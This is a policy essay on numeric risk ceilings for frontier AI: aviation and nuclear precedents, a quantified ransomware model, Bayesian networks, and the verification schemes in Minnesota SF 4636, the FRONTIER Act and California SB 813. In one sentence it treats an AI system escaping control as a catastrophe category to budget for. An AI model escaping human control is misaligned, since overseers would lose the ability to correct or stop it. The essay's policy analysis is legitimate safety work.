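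A dated baseline helps with part of the problem because it doesn't shift when a competitor releases a more powerful model. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic judges its models' help with new weapons against a world where the best AI models available are those from 2023. A government could write the ability and the baseline into law, and have a technical body choose new tests every year and announce the passing score before any company runs them.

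## Ceilings on the estimated chance of a catastrophe

A capability threshold limits only one of the factors that determine how much harm a model does. A government could cover all of them with a risk threshold, a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require each developer to keep the estimated chance of its models causing a disaster below 1 in 10,000 a year. Aircraft and nuclear regulators have for decades set such limits on events too rare to count.

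### Limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| A failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely (US) | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Death caused by a nuclear plant (US) | 0.1% of the background risk, for early deaths and for cancer separately |
| Death of a member of the public caused by a nuclear plant (UK) | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |

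*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites 1988 FAA guidance for the aircraft limit and the country's nuclear regulator for the British figures. The American nuclear goal is in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such limits. When a risk falls between the two British figures, the British regulator tests whether reducing it further is worth the cost. The American nuclear regulator uses its goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

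No manufacturer could prove through flights alone that an aircraft meets the limit. By the rule of three, it would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft 1,000 years at 3,000 hours a year each. Engineers instead calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the chances of smaller failures. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of both methods to a reactor safety study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975.

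Suppose an aircraft has two control systems, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, and it crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash is

$$10^{-5}\times10^{-5}=10^{-10}$$

per hour, ten times better than the limit requires. But suppose 1 in 100 failures has a cause that disables both systems, such as a bug in software they share. The chance is then about 1 in 10 million per hour, 100 times worse than the limit allows. The manufacturer can measure the failure rate of one system with a few hundred thousand hours of testing. The total still depends on what it assumes about shared causes.

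These methods need a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail. That list is harder for AI developers to write than for reactor engineers, who work with a known set of pumps and valves. A general-purpose model can fail, or help an attacker, in ways that nobody has thought of.

### Laws that define a catastrophe but not its acceptable chance

California's SB 53 comes close to setting the severity part of a risk threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, whose incident categories match California's, requires large developers to publish frameworks for severe harms such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The AI company xAI's framework uses a similar definition of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

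These texts define how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe but set no limit on its probability. SB 53 requires developers to define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the results, so each company still decides what probability is acceptable.

A legislature would have to add a probability and a period to turn such a definition into a ceiling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that 12 months would fit companies' planning, but notes that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so harm that starts with this year's model could fall outside the period. The law would also need a rule on causation. Under the legal "but-for" test, a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. That test alone would cover very many remote effects, so the law might count only harm that comes directly from developing, deploying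 or using the model.

### Arguments for and against a cap on risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that a risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it limits the harm society cares about and doesn't restrict abilities that turn out to be harmless. A risk threshold can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Setting the threshold before the company estimates its risk prevents the company from declaring whatever estimate it gets acceptable. The company can choose how to get below the threshold, which gives it a reason to invent cheaper safeguards.

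The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Past incidents provide little data, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how many expected deaths are worth accepting for faster medical research. Koessler and her co-authors reply that companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they release a model.

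They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds. A company would choose an acceptable risk, model how its AI could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. A simple version is

$$n\times u\times s\le c$$

where n is the number of groups that try to cause a catastrophe each year, u is how much the model raises their chance of success, s is the share that get past the safeguards, and c is the ceiling. Suppose two groups try each year, the safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000, and the ceiling is 1 in 10,000. Then

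$$u\le\frac{0.0001}{2\times0.001}=0.05$$

so the model may raise a group's chance of success by up to 5 percentage points. An uplift trial could check this with about 300 people per group, if 5% succeed with or without AI. But if ten groups try each year instead of two, the limit falls to 1 point, and the trial would need about 7,400 people per group. For an open-weight model with no working safeguards, even two groups would bring the limit down to 0.005 points, which no trial could measure.

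This is a sensible use of an uncertain estimate, because a company can test its model against the resulting capability threshold before release. But the threshold is only as good as the guess about how many groups will try. Koessler and her co-authors accept this, and say that until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeds one might have to notify its regulator or run more tests.

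### Where a number could come from

The few numbers in AI companies' frameworks mostly describe models' abilities rather than the chance of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. The start-up Magic has a threshold for models that make it at least ten times cheaper to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed the figure.

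Regulators in other industries have chosen acceptable probabilities in three ways, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Most seem to have copied another industry or country, which may explain why a limit of 1 in a million per year for an individual's death is so common. A few weighed costs against benefits. For example, maritime regulators worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death and applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

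If a government copies an existing ceiling, the number will vary widely depending on whose ceiling it copies. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Even for the same technology, the United States aims to keep the chance of a large radiation release below 1 in 100,000 per year, while France and Russia aim for 1 in 10 million.

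*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that society should tolerate a much lower chance of human extinction from AI than of a skyscraper collapsing. It lists a European standard of about 1 in 10 million per year for the failure of buildings such as concert halls. Its reasoning implies a lower ceiling than that for extinction, though it does not name a figure. The argument does not apply directly to SB 53's definition, because an event that kills 51 people is far less severe than extinction. A government would probably need several ceilings, stricter for worse events.

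### A risk model for ransomware

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI. In the example they set out in full, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a medium-sized company through a flaw in software that faces the internet. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The calculation has these steps:

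1. **Count the attackers.** The researchers start with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators. They assume that about 200 are gangs of the right size, that 80 of those target companies like this one, that 32 both steal and encrypt data, and that about 10 get in through software flaws.
2. **Estimate the attempts.** Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year.
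3. **Estimate the chance of success.** The attack has nine steps that can fail, such as getting in, spreading through the network and encrypting files. The model multiplies the chances of success at each step, given that the previous step worked, and gets 6.4%.
4. **Estimate the damage.** A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 and the rest pay nothing.
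5. **Multiply.** Without AI, the expected damage is about

$$10\times200\times0.064\times\$0.8\text{ million}\approx\$102\text{ million a year}$$

6. **Ask experts what AI changes.** Nine cybersecurity experts saw tasks from two benchmarks of hacking ability. For each task, they estimated what the numbers above would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve it. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study.
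7. **Simulate.** A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies them. After 100,000 rounds, the results show how uncertain the total is. This is called Monte Carlo simulation.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps makes the result sensitive to small changes in them. If each of the nine steps worked 74% of the time, about 6.7% of attacks would succeed. If AI raised each step's success rate to 79%, 12% of attacks would succeed.

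The human experts worked on only this one scenario, which took 50 sets of estimates from each of them. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, with the following results. Ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks |
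|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The 6.4% in the table is a product of best guesses, while the figures with AI are the most common results of a simulation, which tend to be lower when the range has a long upper tail. The table therefore does not show that AI makes attacks less likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues compare averages instead and find that the AI of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

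The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall seems to be an artefact of the ranges they gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those used for the calculation without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the attack hasn't changed.

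The ranges are very wide. With the AI of October 2025, the upper end for yearly damage is about 200 times the lower end. Human experts also predicted much larger increases than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar chances of success at each step, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, their total would be about 1/37 of the human experts' total.

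Human experts also make mistakes. One predicted that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they had overlooked the value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that experts may overrate a risk because of a recent, well-publicized failure.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their model's exact numbers. The model is more useful for showing which factors matter and where experts disagree. It leaves out defenders' use of AI and assumes that attackers can get past all safeguards, and both choices raise its estimate of the damage.

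The model implies about 128 successful attacks a year without AI, costing about $0.8 million each. None would come near SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so a developer could add a great deal to this damage without changing the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Estimating that chance would require separate modeling of the rare attacks that do extreme damage. Murray and colleagues recognize that asking experts for averages handles such attacks poorly.

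### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain facts affect one another. Each node is a fact, such as whether an AI system can write expert-level malware, with a probability for each possible answer. Arrows show which facts influence others. When new evidence changes one node, the network recalculates the rest.

SaferAI represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but each one traces a single kind of attack through to its cost. Jackson and colleagues want a network that covers more of the factors that affect cyber risk, including defences, and estimates whether the risk has crossed a threshold. They criticize companies for currently using thresholds that treat a model as risky above a certain level of ability and safe below it, when the evidence usually supports only a probability.

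A small example shows the difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can write expert-level malware. If it can, the chance of a major attack this year is 3%, and if it can't, the chance is 0.5%. The overall chance is then

$$0.2\times3\%+0.8\times0.5\%=1\%$$

Testers now run an exercise that a model with this ability would pass 90% of the time and a model without it 10% of the time, and the model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises to

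$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx69\%$$

The chance of a major attack rises to about 2.2%. Under a ceiling of 2%, the company would have to act, even though the test has not proved that the model has the ability. If better defences later halved the chance of an attack, the estimate would fall to 1.1% and the company could relax its safeguards.

The method needs a lot of numbers. If a node depends on ten yes-or-no facts, someone has to supply a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

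*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 people, predicts that regulators will need several models rather than one. If models with different assumptions agree, their result deserves more confidence, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters most. But the models could all be wrong in the same direction. Most assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. This is the same problem as the aircraft's shared software bug. Each model also covers only the scenarios its builders chose, so adding up the scenarios may give a lower bound on total risk rather than the upper bound that a ceiling needs.

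### What experience could confirm

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against past floods. Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophes in this way, because there have been too few developers for too short a time. To confirm a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per developer per year with 95% confidence, a regulator would need

$$\frac{3}{0.0001}=30{,}000$$

developer-years without a catastrophe. Ten developers would take 3,000 years to provide them. Five quiet years from ten developers would show only that the yearly chance per developer is probably below 6%, which is 600 times the ceiling. Even that assumes that the risk stays constant, although the models change every few months.

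A regulator can check parts of an estimate much sooner. Uplift trials can test how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success, and attempts to break the safeguards can test the assumed share that get through. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also recommends varying each input to see how much the estimate changes, so that researchers can focus on the inputs that matter. None of these checks would reveal a path to disaster that the model leaves out.

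### Dividing a national ceiling among ten developers

A ceiling on each developer's risk does not limit the country's total risk. If ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one of them causes one is about 1 in 1,000. Over ten years, it is about 1 in 100.

A government that wanted a national ceiling of 1 in 10,000 could give each of the ten developers a limit of 1 in 100,000. If all ten met it, the national risk would stay within the ceiling even if their risks were related, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never be greater than the sum of the separate chances. The stricter limit would be even harder to confirm from experience, because that would take 300,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

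With equal shares, an eleventh developer entering the market would either raise the national total or force the other ten to become safer. The government could avoid this by keeping part of the national ceiling in reserve for newcomers. A company could also gain a second allowance by splitting in two, unless the government treated companies under common ownership as one developer. Shares based on revenue would account for differences in company size, but they would let the richest companies impose the most risk on everyone else.

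Each developer's limit may also have to cover several kinds of disaster. A company with a limit of 1 in 100,000 might allow 4 in a million for biological weapons, 4 in a million for cyberattacks and 2 in a million for an AI system that escapes control. The regulator could fix these shares or let the company choose. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, about the same total. A single limit lets a company cut whichever risk is cheapest to reduce, but also lets it hide a high estimate for one risk behind a low estimate for another.

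The shares add up to the national total only if every risk is assigned to a developer. As with uplift, all ten developers would therefore need to use the same fixed baseline, so that none could leave out a risk because a competitor's model also poses it.

### Estimates made to order

A company whose product depends on a low estimate has a strong reason to produce one. Koessler and her co-authors warn that it could use the uncertainty to reach the answer it wants and still look rigorous. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* objects to regulation that invites "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

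The ransomware model shows how easy this would be. Suppose a company keeps the 6.4% chance of success but chooses the lower end of the published range for everything else, with 1 gang, 75 attempts and $350,000 in damage per attack. The estimated yearly damage without AI falls from $102 million to about $1.7 million. A critic who chose the upper ends would get about $2.4 billion. Each choice looks defensible on its own, but all of them are very unlikely to be right at once.

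The best reply is that outsiders can at least see what the company has done. An auditor who reads "1 gang" can ask for the evidence, but has nothing to check if the company just calls the risk "acceptable". Outsiders can also compare the assumptions with known totals. Murray and colleagues did this by scaling up their gangs' income to the whole ransomware trade, which gave about $600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million, so the assumptions are at least roughly the right size. With the low-end figures of 75 attempts and an average ransom of $50,000, the same check would have given about $72 million, which is far too low. The check would not have exposed a mistaken assumption of a single gang, because it scales up the income per gang regardless of how many gangs there are. An auditor would need other evidence for the number of gangs.

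Auditing works only if the auditor is independent and can see the details. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that no organisation should both help a developer with its model and audit it later. It suggests publishing the general findings and giving the sensitive parts only to trusted technical bodies, because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. Koessler and her co-authors suggest having different people estimate different steps, so that no one person can steer the total towards a convenient answer.

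A regulator could also set the inputs that describe criminals and their victims rather than the AI system, such as the three that cut the ransomware estimate to $1.7 million. It could set them for every developer, using police and intelligence data that companies don't have. Each developer would then estimate only how much its model helps an attacker and how often its safeguards fail, and outside testers can check both estimates.

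The regulator would still have to say which part of the range must be below the ceiling. If the limit on ransomware damage were $500 million a year, the most likely estimate with the AI of October 2025 would be well below it, but the 95th percentile of $1.7 billion would exceed it. Requiring the upper end to pass would reward companies for reducing uncertainty, but it could also reward false confidence, because a company whose experts all gave narrow ranges would pass more easily than one whose experts admitted their uncertainty. The regulator should therefore choose the experts itself.

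## Laws and bills that ask for acceptable levels of risk

A government that doubts its ability to set and check a number can license private experts to do part of the work. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments set the outcome, licensed private regulators compete to achieve it, and AI companies be required to buy services from one of these regulators. Several American laws and bills now provide for similar private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). But none of these laws or bills sets the outcome as a number, which was the government's main task in the original proposal.

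### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark allow the government to state an outcome as a metric or as a principle. They give examples of both:

| Field | Metric | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | A threshold for accident rates | Public confidence in road safety |
| Banking | A threshold for consumers' access to credit | Transactions that investigators can trace |
| Drones with facial recognition | A threshold for the likelihood that malicious users get into the software | Realistic consent to being recognized |

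A harm target has to be a metric, because under a principle such as public confidence, someone else still has to decide how many accidents are acceptable.

A private regulator gets its licence by showing that its methods achieve the required outcome. It can then write rules, inspect and fine its client companies, or build software that monitors them. The government checks the results, for example by auditing random samples of a bank's transactions for money laundering, and can revoke a regulator's licence if its clients' results are poor. The government would supervise perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

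Because the government sets the limit on harm, private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much harm they allow. If the law capped injury crashes at one per million miles, no regulator could attract car companies by allowing two. One regulator might inspect cars' software while another analysed their driving data, and car companies would choose whichever was cheaper.

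Hadfield, then an adviser to OpenAI, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admit several limits. An industry with only two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators. Even with six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and a regulator that lost one client for being too strict could lose half its income. Private regulators might also help their clients cheat, and governments might fail to supervise them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

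The proposal also depends on the government being able to observe results. It can observe car crashes and fraud, but a regulator of catastrophic risk could do poor work for decades before a disaster revealed it. The government would have to judge that regulator by its methods and estimates, which requires the kind of expertise the proposal assumes governments lack.

### The laws and bills compared

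Three texts show how far legislators have moved away from setting a fixed outcome. *SF 4636* (2026), a Minnesota bill, covers injuries and property damage from AI in general. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Of the three, only California's SB 813 has become law, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides its final text.

| | Who chooses the acceptable level | Number for acceptable risk | What follows from missing it | Status |
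|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's SF 4636 | Each IVO, subject to approval by the state's commerce commissioner | None in the bill, but each IVO must propose target levels | The IVO can lose its licence, and the company can lose its verification | Introduced in March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, in words; each IVO proposes the metrics | None | The IVO can lose its licence; the government can restrict the model only if the risk is imminent | Introduced on July 23, 2026 |
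| California's SB 813 | Nobody | None | Nothing, since there is no level to miss | Signed on September 9, 2026 |

Virginia and Connecticut have taken smaller steps. Virginia ordered a study that must consider measurable metrics. The study could recommend a limit, but companies would not have to meet it. Connecticut passed a pilot.

### Minnesota's ceiling of zero

The Minnesota bill comes closest to requiring harm targets. An IVO must propose a definition of acceptable risk, metrics, target levels for those metrics, and supporting data for each risk it wants to verify. The commissioner can license the IVO for that risk after finding its plan adequate. For example, an IVO could propose the imaginary chatbot rule's limit of 2 hospital admissions per million user-years.

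The bill then undermines these targets by requiring the commissioner to revoke an IVO's licence if a verified system "causes material harm" of the type that the acceptable level was meant to prevent. One injury would be enough, even if the system caused far less harm than its target allowed.

Suppose an IVO verifies a chatbot with 50 million user-years a year, and every admission counts as material harm that the chatbot caused. The target allows 100 admissions. If the chatbot's true rate is only a hundredth of the target, it will average one admission a year, and the chance of at least one is

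$$1-e^{-1}\approx63\%$$

To keep the yearly chance of revocation below 5%, the IVO would need a chatbot with about 1 admission per billion user-years, roughly 2,000 times stricter than its own target.

Read literally, this sets the IVO a limit of zero harm. The commissioner may let the IVO fix the problem before it loses its licence, and the IVO could dispute whether the system caused the harm. Neither option depends on the target level, so an IVO with one injury among its clients' users could be in the same legal position as one with 1,000.

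The zero ceiling also doesn't apply directly to AI companies. Verification is voluntary, and a company whose system hurts someone pays no fine under the bill. The ceiling would probably lead IVOs to avoid popular products and common harms, where a government could measure a target most reliably. The bill could instead require revocation when an IVO's clients exceed the target over a stated period, with an allowance for chance.

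An IVO could also change its target after getting the licence. The bill lets it update any part of its plan to take advantage of better technology. Changes take effect as soon as the IVO notifies the commissioner, who then has six months to reject them. The IVO would have to explain how a looser target improved its work, but that target could apply for months before the commissioner rejected it.

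### The FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks

The FRONTIER Act gives every IVO the same definition. Risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. If B is the expected benefit per year, L the loss from one catastrophe and p its yearly probability, a simple version is

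$$p\times L<B \qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{B}{L}$$

The highest acceptable probability therefore rises with the model's benefits. For a model that brings $10 billion of benefits a year, it would be:

| Loss from one catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance per year |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 10% |
| $2 billion | Any, even 100% |

A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in property losses counts as a catastrophe under the bill. A model certain to cause one such attack every year would still pass this test, because its benefits would be five times as large as the loss. Even the 1% in the first row is 100 times a ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

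Counting benefits makes sense because a fixed ceiling treats a model that speeds up medical research the same as one that mainly writes advertisements, and keeping the first off the market could lead to more deaths than releasing it. Doctors weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects for a similar reason. But a patient who takes a drug bears most of its risk, while someone who dies in an AI-assisted pandemic may never have used the model. The definition doesn't distinguish between benefits to the company's customers and losses to everyone else.

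It also doesn't require cheap safety improvements. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits and $5 billion of expected catastrophic losses, and a $10 million safeguard would halve those losses. The model passes without the safeguard because its benefits exceed its expected losses. A test like the British nuclear regulator's, which compares each further reduction in risk with its cost, would require the safeguard.

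The permitted risk would depend heavily on who estimates the benefits. Developers have an incentive to estimate them generously, which would raise the permitted risk just as a low estimate of the danger would. Under the bill, IVOs would propose the metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to approve them.

The wording also leaves the baseline unclear. One clause excludes information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. But another clause counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's free model makes such help publicly available.

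### What a developer would face under the FRONTIER Act

The duty to hire an IVO applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The IVO must report at least every six months, and the process after each report has fixed steps:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about any recommended corrections.
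2. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

A developer that skips these steps or refuses to hire an IVO can be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for failing to reach the acceptable level of risk. If the IVO says the developer's actions aren't enough, the developer can still comply with this part of the bill by reporting that opinion on time, unless later regulations make the corrections compulsory.

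Under the government's strongest power in the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order a model suspended or restricted if it poses an "imminent" catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison. A model whose risks slightly outweighed its benefits, with no disaster imminent, would be unacceptable under the bill's definition but probably wouldn't qualify for an order.

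The number with the clearest penalty could be one that the developer sets itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework, state the risk thresholds they use and comply with the framework, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 could therefore break the law by exceeding that level, which gives developers the same reason to stay vague as California's law does. The Under Secretary could prevent this vagueness by requiring numbers in the minimum standards for frameworks.

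The bill treats IVOs more sensibly than Minnesota's does. An IVO must lose its licence if the models it verified fail to meet the acceptable level of risk, unless it shows that it found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, whereas an IVO in Minnesota could lose its licence over a harm it had warned about.

### The federal bill's prospects and its effect on states

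Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). OpenAI supports the outside reviews the bill would require (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

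Eleven AI bills in Congress cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. Without such duties, a state could hardly enforce its own ceiling on those risks, because it would have no way to check compliance. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such time limit.

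States could still protect minors from AI systems, including from content that promotes self-harm, so a state version of the imaginary chatbot rule would have a good chance of surviving if it covered only users under 18.

### California's law without a risk level

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much closer to a regulatory market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, describes a version in which the Attorney General would designate private certifiers for three years at a time. Each certifier would have had to present a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". Legislators later removed this requirement, along with a special legal protection for certified developers.

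The enacted version doesn't mention acceptable risk. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating IVOs, covering their expertise, their independence and how they assess risks. Applicants have to name the metrics they propose to use but don't have to say what result would be good enough. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

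The agency must consider matters such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend an IVO. The list doesn't include harm caused by the systems the IVO assessed, although the agency could add other grounds. An honest, well-run IVO with a lenient standard could therefore keep its designation while those systems hurt many people.

The law could still help a later government set targets. It requires IVOs to send the state yearly summaries of their standards and methods, though not to publish their results. Legislators could use these summaries to see which metrics auditors find usable. The governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

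### Who should choose the number

Supporters of letting IVOs set the number argue that legislators can't keep it current, since a fixed benchmark score can be out of date before a bill becomes law. An IVO could revise its tests as soon as a new model made them obsolete. Hadfield and Clark add that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed requirements, and that governments struggle to hire people who have it.

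This is a good argument for letting experts choose the tests, but a weaker one for letting them choose how much harm is acceptable. A limit of 2 hospital admissions per million user-years doesn't become outdated when a company releases a new model. The public might later want a stricter limit, but elected officials are well placed to notice that.

Hadfield and Clark themselves regard this as a political choice. They contrast it with the safety standards that a private body, the Franklin Institute, wrote in response to steam boiler explosions on American riverboats in the 1830s. Nobody wanted boilers to explode, so engineers could settle the details without much public debate. AI standards often involve trade-offs between people, such as how much discrimination to allow from a hiring tool in exchange for efficiency. Hadfield and Clark criticize the proposed EU AI Act for leaving such choices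 to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of industry experts.

Competition makes the problem worse when IVOs choose their own targets. Suppose one IVO in Minnesota proposes a limit of 1 injury per million user-years and another proposes 5, and the commissioner finds both plans adequate. Only the second IVO can verify a company whose product causes 3 injuries per million user-years, so the stricter IVO loses business because of its target. Hadfield and Clark's fixed outcome would prevent this kind of competition.

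The commissioner can reject an IVO's plan as too lenient only with some idea of the highest acceptable level of risk, and could publish that level for everyone. Otherwise, the first approved plan may become the real standard without any public debate about the level it sets.

Independence rules would remove some of the pressure. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion piece in Accounting Today, argues that the FRONTIER Act still lacks truly independent verification. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations. California's law lets the assessed company pay its IVO at market rates but forbids payments that depend on the result. That prevents a direct bribe, but the company can still choose a different IVO the next year.

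A legislature could set the ceiling on harm, let an agency adjust it after public consultation, and leave the methods to IVOs. The FRONTIER Act does something similar for training compute. It sets a threshold that the Under Secretary must review at least every two years and can raise but not lower.

This division works less well for proxies, because the level and the method depend on each other. If IVOs chose how to grade a chatbot's answers, they could loosen a 1% limit on bad answers without changing the number, so an agency would have to set both the limit and the grading method.

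### Legal protection in exchange for verification

A voluntary system has to give companies a reason to join. In 2025 Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed that licensed private bodies certify AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models, unless the developer had been reckless. Supporters argue that companies would accept real oversight in return for legal certainty, and that expert certifiers would judge safety better than juries, which see one tragic case at a time.

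Critics object that legal protection weakens a company's reason to prevent harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent injuries for which the company would otherwise pay $5 million. The company saves money by adding it. If legal protection means that victims recover only a fifth as much, the safeguard saves the company just $1 million, which is less than it costs. The certifier would then have to require the safeguard, so preventing these injuries would depend on the certifier's standard. Protection also makes a lenient certifier more attractive, because its clients get the same legal benefit for less work.

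The laws and bills resolve this dispute in different ways:

| Text | Protection for the AI company | Protection for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of SB 813 | Courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise | None mentioned in the summaries |
| SB 813 as enacted | A court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case | None |
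| Minnesota's SF 4636 | Courts presume that the company isn't liable for a verified risk, unless the injured person shows otherwise | None |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Immunity from suits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct |

Minnesota's presumption is broader than Ball's protection, because it covers injuries that the system itself causes as well as those due to misuse. It also fits poorly with the rule on revocation, because an IVO could lose its licence over a death caused by a verified chatbot while the company was presumed not liable for it. The presumption's effect in court is uncertain, because injured people usually have to prove their case anyway and the bill doesn't say how much evidence would overcome the presumption.

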